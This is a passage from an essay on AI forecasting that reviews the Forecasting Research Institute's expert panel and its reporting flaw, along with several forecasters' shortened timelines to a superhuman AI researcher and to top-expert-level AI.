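Forecasting panels can follow opinion more closely than surveys that come out every year or two. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts and the public by the Forecasting Research Institute. But wording can distort these results too. The institute first presented one set of answers as the experts' own probabilities for slow or rapid progress by 2030, although it had asked them to predict how the panel would judge the matter. It corrected the report after criticism. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* cites an earlier study by the institute in which a change of format altered the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by a factor of 750,000.

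Individual forecasters have quickly shortened their timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026) that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI, an AI that equals top experts in nearly every field, would arrive before 2028. Lifland had given a median of 2035 for TED-AI in an interview released that August. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel, who had doubted that current methods could produce human-like learners, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

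These forecasts address the last step more directly than the academic surveys do, but they don't estimate it separately. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. That year covers every remaining stage, with no separate figure for the last one. The outside forecasters whom Kokotajlo and Lifland consulted for AI 2027 published no estimate of the last step either.

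The November dates imply that Lifland and colleagues still expect other fields to follow AI research closely. Both forecasts have the same deadline, which suggests they think an SAR built in 2027 would often lead to TED-AI before the end of that year. But their biggest reason for the new dates was METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, which is much better evidence about when an SAR will arrive than about how soon it could practise medicine or law.
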